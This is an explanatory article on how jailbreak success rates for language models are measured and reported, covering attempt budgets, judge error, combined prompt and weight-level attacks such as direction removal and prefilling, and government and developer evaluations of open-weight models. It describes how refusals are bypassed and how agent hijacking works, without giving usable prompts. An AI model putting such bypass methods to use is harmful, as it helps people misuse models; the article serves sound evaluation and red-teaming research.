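The proposed test on Llama-2 7B has to distinguish between two outcomes, and changing the judge or allowing more attempts can shift a success rate by more than the gap between them. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a position paper presented at NeurIPS 2025, explains when a difference between two success rates is evidence about the attacks or models being compared.

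### Two conditions for comparing rates

An attack success rate is an estimate from one set of requests, answers and labels. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an evaluator should first define the probability that the rate estimates. That means saying what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the test represents, and what the attacker is allowed to do.

Two attack success rates are comparable only if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and each rate estimates its own probability accurately, which they call measurement validity. Comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would fail the first condition. Chouldechova and colleagues found that well-known jailbreak papers make comparisons of this kind. The problem is easy to miss because papers use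 the term "attack success rate" for different quantities. It usually means the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded, but papers differ in how many attempts they allow.

### Attempt budgets

Their main example is a published comparison on Llama-2 13B between GCG and generation exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and samples answers under many decoding settings (the rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities). Generation exploitation scored 89% and GCG 31%. But generation exploitation drew eight answers under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most harmful one. GCG got one answer per request. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is

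$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{392} \approx 98\%.$$

The comparison therefore can't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts too, using the suffixes it produces during optimization.

The 98% applies to a single request. Across a test set, the success rate usually rises more slowly because requests differ in difficulty, as *Application*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains. Suppose one request in ten has a 10% chance of success per attempt and the rest have none. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, but after 392 attempts the success rate across the set is only 10%.

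Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repeated requests without any jailbreak. They sent 160 plain requests to Llama-2 7B 50 times each, at a very high temperature (a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely), and the judge labeled at least one answer as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, with about as many attempts, the best scored 88% and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies did not use identical judges. The 83% is also probably too high, because very high temperatures tend to produce garbled text that a judge may mislabel as harmful.

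In a later experiment at an ordinary temperature, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to Llama-2 7B. With one answer per request, none succeeded. With 100 answers per request, 50% of the requests got at least one harmful answer according to a language model applying a published rubric, and about 42% according to an informal reading by one of the researchers. Repetition alone therefore had a large effect, even by the lower figure.

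Changing how many answers each attack is allowed per request can also reverse their ranking. On the model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that a rewriting attack with up to 25 answers had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for a fictional-scenario attack with one answer. When both were allowed up to five, the fictional-scenario attack reached 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The second comparison also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers explains only part of the reversal.

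### Unequal budgets in a combined test

The same mistake can make two independent attacks appear to reinforce each other. An evaluator with ten jailbreak prompts and ten settings of an internal intervention would naturally run each prompt alone, each setting alone, and then all 100 pairs. Suppose every prompt and every setting has an independent 1% chance of working on each run, and the model never gives a harmful answer without an attack. A run that combines a prompt with a setting then succeeds 1.99% of the time, as independence predicts.

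| Runs per request | Prompts alone | Intervention alone | Both | Independence prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for each attack alone, 100 for both | 9.6% | 9.6% | 86.6% | 18.2% |
| 100 in every arm | 63.4% | 63.4% | 86.6% | 86.6% |

In the first row, the combined rate is more than four times the sum of the single rates. That would normally be strong evidence of a joint effect, but the whole excess disappears when each prompt and each setting is run ten times alone. The no-attack arm also needs 100 runs, because plain requests sometimes succeed when repeated.

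The false effect comes from random sampling. If the model always gave the same answer to the same input, repeating a prompt would add nothing, and any pair that succeeded where its prompt and setting both failed alone would show a real joint effect. Real tests, such as the 96-configuration search for direction removal, fall between these cases. Nguyen and colleagues add that attacks can differ in effort even when they use the same number of answers, since some also use computation for gradients or a second model.

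### Judge error and its correction

Even with equal budgets, the judge may be wrong. Its sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of harmful answers that it labels harmful, and its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of harmless answers that it labels harmless. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the judge will on average report

$$p = q_1\,\alpha + (1 - q_0)(1 - \alpha).$$

Two reported rates may not be comparable even if the judge is equally accurate on both models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are 60% for the first model and 46% for the second, because most of the judge's errors are false alarms on the first and misses on the second.

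An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language-model judges. In the paper's example, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above it. With such a judge, an attack that never works would have a measured success rate of 30%.

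To estimate the two error rates, people have to label a sample of the answers. Lee and colleagues calculate that when this judge's measured rate is 30%, about 200 labels are needed to get a confidence interval less than ten points wide, however many answers the judge has scored. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the judge is little better than chance. An evaluator can reuse one set of labels for several models only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them.

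That condition is likely to fail in a combined test, because two attacks at once may produce stranger text than either alone. Suppose two attacks are independent and each truly succeeds on 10% of requests, so together they succeed on 19%. The judge correctly flags 90% of harmful answers in every arm. It wrongly flags 40% of harmless answers in the combined arm, where many answers are garbled and contain alarming fragments, but only 5% in the other three arms.

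| Arm | True rate | Reported rate | Corrected with the first three arms' error rates | Corrected with the arm's own error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Either attack alone | 10% | 13.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Both attacks | 19% | 49.5% | 52.4% | 19% |

The reported single-attack rates add up to 27%, and independence predicts a combined rate of 21%, so the reported 49.5% falsely suggests a large joint effect. Correcting every arm with error rates measured on single attacks makes this apparent effect slightly larger. The problem can be detected only with labels from the combined arm.

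Classifier error could explain the SteerMoE results, but only if the error rate was far higher than the 40% in the example. On GPT-OSS-120B with AIM, Llama Guard 3 labelled all 50 combined answers harmful. If the attacks were independent, it must have mislabelled nearly every harmless answer. That is plausible only if nearly all of those answers were of a kind that the classifier consistently mislabels. Partial answers might be such a kind, since this classifier usually labels them harmful. Reading the 50 answers would show whether the labels were wrong.

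Judge errors also accumulate over attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false alarm rate, given 50 harmless answers per request, would wrongly count about 39.5% of requests as successes if its errors were independent. An evaluation that allows many attempts per request therefore needs a judge with a very low false alarm rate.

### How far judges disagree with people and each other

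Recent estimates of judge accuracy range from over 90% down to about chance, and much of the gap comes from which answers researchers chose to test. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six common judges with human labels on two sets of answers. On the first set, which included refusals, the best judge, JADES, matched the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8% of failed attempts as successful. StrongREJECT's rubric matched them 89.5% of the time, and HarmBench's classifier, the main judge in the direction-removal tests, matched them 88.3% of the time. JADES's developers also built that set, so it may favour their judge, but JADES also ranked first on the other set.

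The second set contained no refusals, and false alarms were a bigger problem there. JailbreakBench's judge was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the answers it labelled successful were failures according to the human annotators. Most of the answers in this set were failures, so a judge could reach high accuracy just by identifying them.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The study collected 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models under several attacks. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, four judges did little better than chance. HarmBench's classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Averaging several judges did not help much, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

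People labelled only answers that another automatic judge had already called harmful, so these figures do not show that judges are useless on a whole test. The selection left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right and concentrated the cases that fool judges. The labels are better evidence of how often apparent successes are false alarms. On one small model, Best-of-N, which tries many slightly altered versions of a request, had the highest success rate before the researchers allowed for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. It is unclear how common false alarms are across the whole dataset, because the paper's count of harmful answers contradicts its percentage.

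Judges also disagree. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a test of multi-turn jailbreaks, two newly released judges gave success rates about 30% apart for the same two models. Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT judge made this mistake less often but also agreed less often with people overall, so neither would be a safe default for every arm of a combined test.

### Not refusing and giving a usable answer

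The crudest judges only check whether an answer contains stock refusal phrases. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared this method and several others with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated harmfulness by an average of 0.48. Its ranking of 17 jailbreaks correlated at −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to rank the less useful jailbreaks higher.

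Their own rubric gives a refusal zero and scores other answers on how specific and how convincing they are, with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

This reduced the average bias to 0.01. HarmBench's classifier did about as well on bias.

The measured success rate can depend heavily on how success is defined. Nguyen and colleagues found that translating requests into rarely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time by phrase matching and 2.7% by the rubric, on the same requests and models. Of the 50 Vicuna answers they read, 31 merely translated the request back into English. The rubric can also give the higher rate. It gave the fictional-scenario attack 37.3%, while a fine-tuned classifier gave it no successes. Nguyen and colleagues had not checked their version of the rubric against human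 labels, so the lower figure is not necessarily the correct one.

An answer can be specific, convincing and wrong. Checking whether harmful instructions work takes expertise and can be dangerous, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse mathematics or biology questions, jailbroke them, and compared the accuracy of the answers with that of the original model. The jailbreak tax is the fraction of accuracy lost, counting only questions that the jailbroken model answered:

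$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{jailbroken accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

The jailbreak tax, the loss of accuracy when a model answers under a jailbreak, reached 92% on mathematics for attacks that rewrite the question, but was almost zero for attacks that fill the prompt with example exchanges. The attacks had similar success rates, so those rates did not reflect this difference.

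Stronger models seem to lose less capability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of 33.1% over 28 jailbreaks for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6. Both models are closed, but if open-weight models follow the same pattern, evaluators can't count on poor answers to limit the harm from the most capable ones.

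### Answer quality under internal interventions

The measured loss from direction removal depends on the task. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), removing the refusal direction changed accuracy on multiple-choice questions by at most 2.1 points in six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found average changes between −4.2 and +0.9 points across 42 edited models. But in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), removal typically lowered scores on hard reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original level. This may be because small errors build up over a long chain of reasoning, while the multiple-choice test allowed only four tokens per answer. Long harmful instructions may be closer to the reasoning tests.

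Steering can do more damage, and the damage grows with its strength. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, counted an answer as harmful only if it was coherent. As they strengthened the steering, the rate of harmful answers rose, then fell as the text became incoherent. A judge that ignored coherence might have reported a steady rise. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) treats a refusal rate as meaningless when at least 25% of the answers are degenerate. An evaluator could apply this rule separately to each arm of a combined test.

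Willingness and knowledge can also vary separately, so models that comply equally often may not be equally dangerous. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures both in models after fine-tuning has removed their refusals. Llama-3.1 8B then complied with 80% of dangerous cybersecurity requests and Llama-3.3 70B with 82%. On a multiple-choice test of related knowledge, where guessing would score 25%, the smaller model scored 44% and the larger one 56%.

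There is less evidence on answer quality when someone uses both kinds of attack. Souly and colleagues included a version of Mixtral already fine-tuned to stop refusing, and their more general finding was that jailbreak prompts made models less able to answer. Once a model no longer refuses, a jailbreak prompt can do little to increase compliance but can still make the answer worse, as prefilling may have done after direction removal.

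### The choice of test requests

Duplicate requests make a test look larger than it is. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench ask for instructions to make a bomb. If a model treats all 24 alike, they can move the success rate by almost five points while adding little more information than one request would. Researchers often use a 50-request subset meant to remove near-duplicates, but the list that Nguyen and colleagues print still has three requests about explosives and three about breaking into government databases. Confidence intervals that treat the 50 requests as independent are therefore somewhat too narrow.

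Other requests are too mild. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests from the study of 17 jailbreaks. In that study, models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests without any attack. One request asks for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one of ten requests in the political category, be borderline for seven and be acceptable for two.

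Mild requests can hide a joint effect. Suppose a model answers 30% of the requests in every arm because they are harmless. On the rest, each attack alone succeeds 10% of the time and the combination succeeds 50% of the time. The measured rates are then 30% with no attack, 37% for each attack alone and 65% for both. The combined rate is below the 74% sum of the two single rates, so the sum bound misses the joint effect. The independence prediction is 43%, because it already accounts for the harmless requests. If neither attack ever turns a harmful answer into a safe one, the evaluator can also subtract the no-attack rate from the sum, which lowers the bound to 44%, below the measured 65%.

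Some requests are impossible to answer well. Souly and colleagues cite a request for a diagnosis that leaves out the symptoms. Such requests lower the attack success rate under a strict judge and raise it under a judge that checks only for refusals.

Comparisons of attack success rates between topics need particular care. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a test set may contain easy requests about one topic and hard ones about another, so a higher rate for crime than for hate speech may reflect only how the requests were written. Disagreement between judges also varies with the kind of harm, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026).

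*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes keeping only the 41 behaviours that judges label most reliably, which raised average accuracy to 70%. This makes the attack success rate more reliable, but it covers fewer harms, since those that are hard to judge, such as subtle propaganda, are likely to drop out. StrongREJECT has 313 requests across six topics, with at least 50 requests each, and involves a similar trade-off. Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. The answers are therefore easy to check, but a model that answers every question may give an attacker little that a search engine would not.

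## Reporting the residual unsafe behaviour of a released model

Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports and model cards for the ten most-downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a published test of the model's behaviour after tampering. Six developers described, at least briefly, how they had curated data for safety, but none mentioned training against tampering or a staged release. Casper and colleagues point out that developers may have taken such steps without reporting them, but that outsiders can judge a model only by what is public.

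Evaluators disagree about what developers should publish. Some report the worst behaviour a determined user can get from the model. Others report how the unmodified model behaves, or assume that someone will remove its refusals and measure what it can do without them.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticise earlier open-weight releases for reporting only how often the released version refuses. They played the role of an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model. They used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss-120b for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability. They then trained it further on biology and cybersecurity, with access to web browsing.

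One biology test shows how refusals can hide ability. The released model scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After the extra training, it scored above the human expert baseline of 20%. In cybersecurity, the released model had never refused the test tasks, and further training barely improved its performance. No version could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

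The retrained model scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on almost every test, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold. The retrained model was at most slightly better at biology than the best open-weight models of the time. Wallace and colleagues did not give those other models the same training, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what open-weight models could already do. But they may have underestimated the absolute ability of gpt-oss, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not put back the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

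They did not add a prompt attack to the retrained model, which had almost no refusals left to overcome. The omission would matter more in a study of how well a model's safeguards resist attacks.

### What outside evaluators test

Government evaluators have tested several of the leading open-weight releases of 2026. One of these evaluations is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had published coding scores for GLM-5.2 but no results for cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards.

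CAISI sent the model 30 openly malicious cyber requests, first alone and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. The model refused most requests both times, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten tasks that asked it, without openly malicious framing, to build working exploits for known software bugs. An evaluator who used only the 30 requests would have thought the model far more restrictive than it was.

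CAISI did not test any version of the model with the refusals removed, and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. This bound is loose even for attacks that use only prompts. Choosing the one jailbreak that works best overall gives a lower success rate than trying all 30 jailbreaks on each request, as an attacker could. With only 30 requests, a jailbreak that never succeeded in testing could still have a true success rate of up to about 12%.

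*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), focuses more on ability. It compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models on 70 short cyber tasks and on longer simulated attacks. The open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. AISI thinks the results slightly underestimate the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

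In July the two institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due for release. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, but completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. The average alone would suggest that the model always gets stuck partway. With only ten runs, the true completion rate could be from under 1% to about 45%.

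In 41 tasks, the same model developed no exploit that achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites that result as a sign that alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. The completed network attack is evidence against this, although the simulated network had no active defenders.

Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, tested GLM-5.2's successor. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, lists the results for each technique, with 50 runs of each: 64% for a cover story, 92% for prefilling the model's reasoning and 100% for direction removal. Vonk lists no combined result. A combined test could not have shown any gain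 over direction removal, which was already at 100%, and adding the cover story to prefilling could have raised the rate by at most eight percentage points over prefilling alone.

Even the 100% applies only to that simulated scenario. According to Vonk, the edited model still refused 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests in another test, down from over 90% before the edit. Vonk also points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that open weights are unsafe.

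Industry tests mostly use only prompt attacks. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a study from the networking company Cisco, tested eight open-weight models with single-turn and multi-turn prompt attacks. The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, compares a model's safety score on plain prompts with its score on jailbroken ones, and so covers two of the four arms.

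| Evaluation | Attacks | Prompt and internal attack together | What it measured | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss | Fine-tuning to remove refusals and add skills | No | Biology and cyber ability | Prompt attacks on the retrained model |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Public jailbreaks, agent hijacking | No | Compliance, detail and ability | Versions with refusals removed |
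| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Repeated tries after a refusal | No | Cyber ability | Other kinds of harm |
| UK AISI / CAISI, Kimi K3 | None | No | Cyber ability | Altered weights |
| Fasano and colleagues, GLM-5.3 | Cover story, prefilling, direction removal | Separate results only | Compliance and cyber ability | A combined rate |
| Chang and colleagues, eight models | Single-turn and multi-turn prompts | No | Resistance to prompt attacks | Internal interventions |

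Results from different evaluators are hard to compare even on the same benchmark. ExploitBench asks models to exploit known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In Anthropic's evaluation, reported by Fasano and colleagues, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. CAISI gave it 61.1%. Vonk explains that CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit, while Anthropic scored every attempt and counted only complete exploits. Both figures can be right, but they give very different impressions of the model.

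### Worst-case reporting

The argument for worst-case reporting is that an attacker needs only one working method and can pick the best one available. A developer who tests three weak attacks and reports the average learns little about what an attacker can do. The argument is stronger for open-weight models, because the attacker can search for methods in private and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

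A worst-case figure reflects only the strongest attack the evaluator found. Casper and colleagues report that researchers often describe their own defences as surviving fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attack such defences, the best survive only a few hundred steps. Casper and colleagues also cite work by Qi and others showing that test results are sensitive to the attack's settings, and that a safeguard can withstand some kinds of tampering but fail against others. A worst-case figure therefore needs a description of who attacked the model, with what methods and for how long. It is more credible if the attackers did not build the defence.

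The evaluator also has to decide which attacks to include. Kuo and colleagues recommend testing more than harmful fine-tuning, since much simpler attacks defeated models hardened against it. Testing every pair of attacks would be impractical, but pairing only the strongest ones would miss some effective combinations. AIM, for example, had no effect on GPT-OSS-120B by itself but was highly effective when combined with a routing change. A better plan is to test many pairs on a few requests, then repeat the most successful pairs on a larger, separate set.

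Worst-case success rates also tend to end up near 100%, where they no longer distinguish between models. The cost of an attack can still distinguish them. Vonk reports that Anthropic spent about $4,400 on compute to remove GLM-5.3's refusals, and that Anthropic thinks an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. If another model cost $400,000 to alter, its safeguards would be useful even if the final success rate were the same. However, Casper and colleagues warn that even a model that resists thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and tens of dollars to break.

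### Average-case reporting

Most users never edit a model's weights. A company that runs an unmodified open-weight model for its customers needs to know how often the model answers harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and whether an ordinary jailbreak works. A worst-case figure of 100% would not help the company choose between two models.

Prompt-only tests are also the right ones when the attacker has no access to the weights. In agent hijacking, for example, someone hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for its user. CAISI used one set of examples to choose the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks and tested it on another set, where GLM-5.2 resisted it every time. Automated searches for new attacks took longer to succeed on GLM-5.2 than on other open-weight models, though not as long as on closed American ones. These results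 are useful to the company but provide almost no information about what a malicious user could do with the weights.

Average-case figures can mislead because people read them as general statements about safety. Ubicloud, a cloud company, found that three of the four 2026 models it compared refused 96% to 99% of HarmBench requests and never complied with stored jailbreak prompts. Ubicloud warns that a buyer who looked only at these results would conclude that leading open-weight models are about as safe as a leading closed one. The stored prompts come from a 2024 test set, so a perfect score may only mean that developers have caught up with old attacks.

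An average also depends on which requests the evaluator includes, so the report should give their source and separate results for each kind of harm.

### Capability-based reporting

A capability-based report describes what the model could do for someone if it never refused. Wallace and colleagues and AISI both take this approach to some extent. It avoids the endless search for the best jailbreak. It also covers what matters most for severe harm, since a model that has no knowledge of a weapon is little use to an attacker even if it never refuses. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* argues for measuring capability after the safeguards are removed, and finds no sign in public documents that leading developers do this comprehensively.

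The evaluator has to remove the refusals, or at least check that they don't affect the score. CAISI measured GLM-5.2's abilities with its refusals still active. This made little difference to the results for building exploits, because the model never refused. Leaving refusals active could make a large difference in biology, as the zero for the released gpt-oss shows.

Capability-based reporting gives developers no credit for safeguards that stop casual misuse, so it could discourage them from building any. It also works poorly for harms that take no special skill, such as harassment or encouraging self-harm, because nearly every chat model is capable of these and the risk depends on whether it does them.

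Evaluators also disagree about whether to report how much danger a new model adds to that of models already available (a marginal comparison) or how dangerous it is in itself (an absolute one). Wallace and colleagues gave the marginal comparison extra weight because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, but they warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single large increase. If each of ten releases scores three points higher than the highest-scoring earlier model, every developer can truthfully report a small increase while the highest available score rises by 30 points.

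For severe harms, a report should start with what the model can do once its refusals are removed, because someone will probably make that version. Vonk notes that altered copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days. For companies that only want to run the model as released, average-case results should come first. Any report that claims a safeguard is robust should include the four-arm test, because ability scores and tests of separate attacks can't show whether the safeguard survives combined attacks.

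### Details that could help attackers

A report that named the best prompt, the experts to suppress and the strength of the intervention would be instructions for attacking the model. Wallace and colleagues published only a general description of their training and did not release the altered model. They judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the small amount of help the description gave attackers.

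The same division works for a combined test. A developer can publish the type of each attack, the success rates, the number of attempts and the cost, and withhold the prompts, vectors and settings. Attackers can infer from even a bare success rate that a combination is worth trying, but both kinds of attack are already widely known. The bigger problem is that readers cannot check the result without the withheld details. To reduce this problem, a developer can give the full method to a government institute or another trusted evaluator, who repeats the test and reports whether it reproduces the figures.

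Developers can fix a weakness in every copy of an open-weight model only before they release the weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks to finish security assessments and strengthen its safeguards. Baptista and Chen quote an observer who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying an open release. Fasano and colleagues still bypassed the safeguards, but a combined test could fit into a delay of this length.

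### A sample report for an invented model

The model Larch-30B and every figure below are invented. Its developer used 100 practice requests to choose one prompt attack and one routing intervention, then tested both on 400 new requests, drawing one answer per request in each arm. People labelled 200 further answers from each arm to check the judge. For 100 of the requests, the developer also drew ten answers each in every arm, and people confirmed each apparent success.

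| Measure | No attack | Prompt attack | Internal intervention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge called harmful | 0 of 400 | 0 of 400 | 0 of 400 | 220 of 400 |
| Harmless answers wrongly flagged | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 20 of 100 |
| Harmful answers correctly flagged | None found | None found | None found | 90 of 100 |
| Corrected attack success rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
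| 95% interval | 0–0.9% | 0–0.9% | 0–0.9% | 40–60% |
| Requests with a harmful answer in ten tries | 0 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Average quality of harmful answers, from 0 to 1 | None found | Too few | Too few | 0.6 |
| Accuracy on 500 harmless expert questions | 62% | 58% | 60% | 47% |

Larch-30B gave no harmful answers under a jailbreak alone or under tampering alone, on 400 requests each, but the combined attack got a harmful answer to about half of the requests. A press release could truthfully call the model "100% safe" against each single attack. Both independence and the sum of the single rates predict a combined rate of 0%.

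The correction lowers the judge's rate for the combined arm from 55% to 50%. The interval is wide because it includes uncertainty about the judge's errors as well as sampling error. The 0.9% limits for the other arms assume that the judge missed no harmful answers. In each of those arms, none of the 200 labelled answers was harmful, which by itself allows a true rate of up to 1.8%. Even with these higher limits, the combined rate is far above the sum of the single rates.

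With ten tries, each attack alone succeeds a few times, so the "100% safe" result came partly from asking only once. But the two attacks' separate success rates still add up to only 3%, compared with 78% for the combination, also with ten tries.

The last two rows show that, under both attacks, the model loses about 24% of its accuracy on harmless expert questions. Its harmful answers therefore probably contain more mistakes than the unmodified model would make, but it is still capable enough to be dangerous if the original model was.

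The report therefore also needs a capability result. Suppose the developer also makes a version of Larch-30B that no longer refuses and gives it 300 questions about a dangerous subject. This version scores 41%. The released version, which refused most of the questions, scores 4%, and the best existing open-weight model scores 38% with its refusals removed. The 95% interval for the three-point difference runs from about −5 to 11 points, so the developer can say that Larch-30B is roughly as capable as the existing model, but not that it adds no capability. The report should give the date of the comparison, because a better open-weight model may appear within months.

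### Duties to report in December 2026

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to carry out and document adversarial tests. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations. Open-weight models in the group are not exempt. Developers must keep the documentation ready for the EU's AI Office, but the Act does not require them to publish the results, and it does not specify which attacks to combine.

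California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies its reporting requirement to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. With each new frontier model, these developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may omit details to protect public safety or trade secrets. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, so a company can release one of the most capable open-weight models and still fall below the revenue threshold.

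Other commitments are voluntary. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. These ask developers to be open about how they assess severe risks, unless doing so would increase the risk. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act.

NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on draft practices for measuring uplift, the extra ability that people gain from using AI. Another NIST document argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their results. For a test of combined attacks, evaluators would then state whether they calculated the expected rate by assuming independence, by using the sum bound or in some other way.
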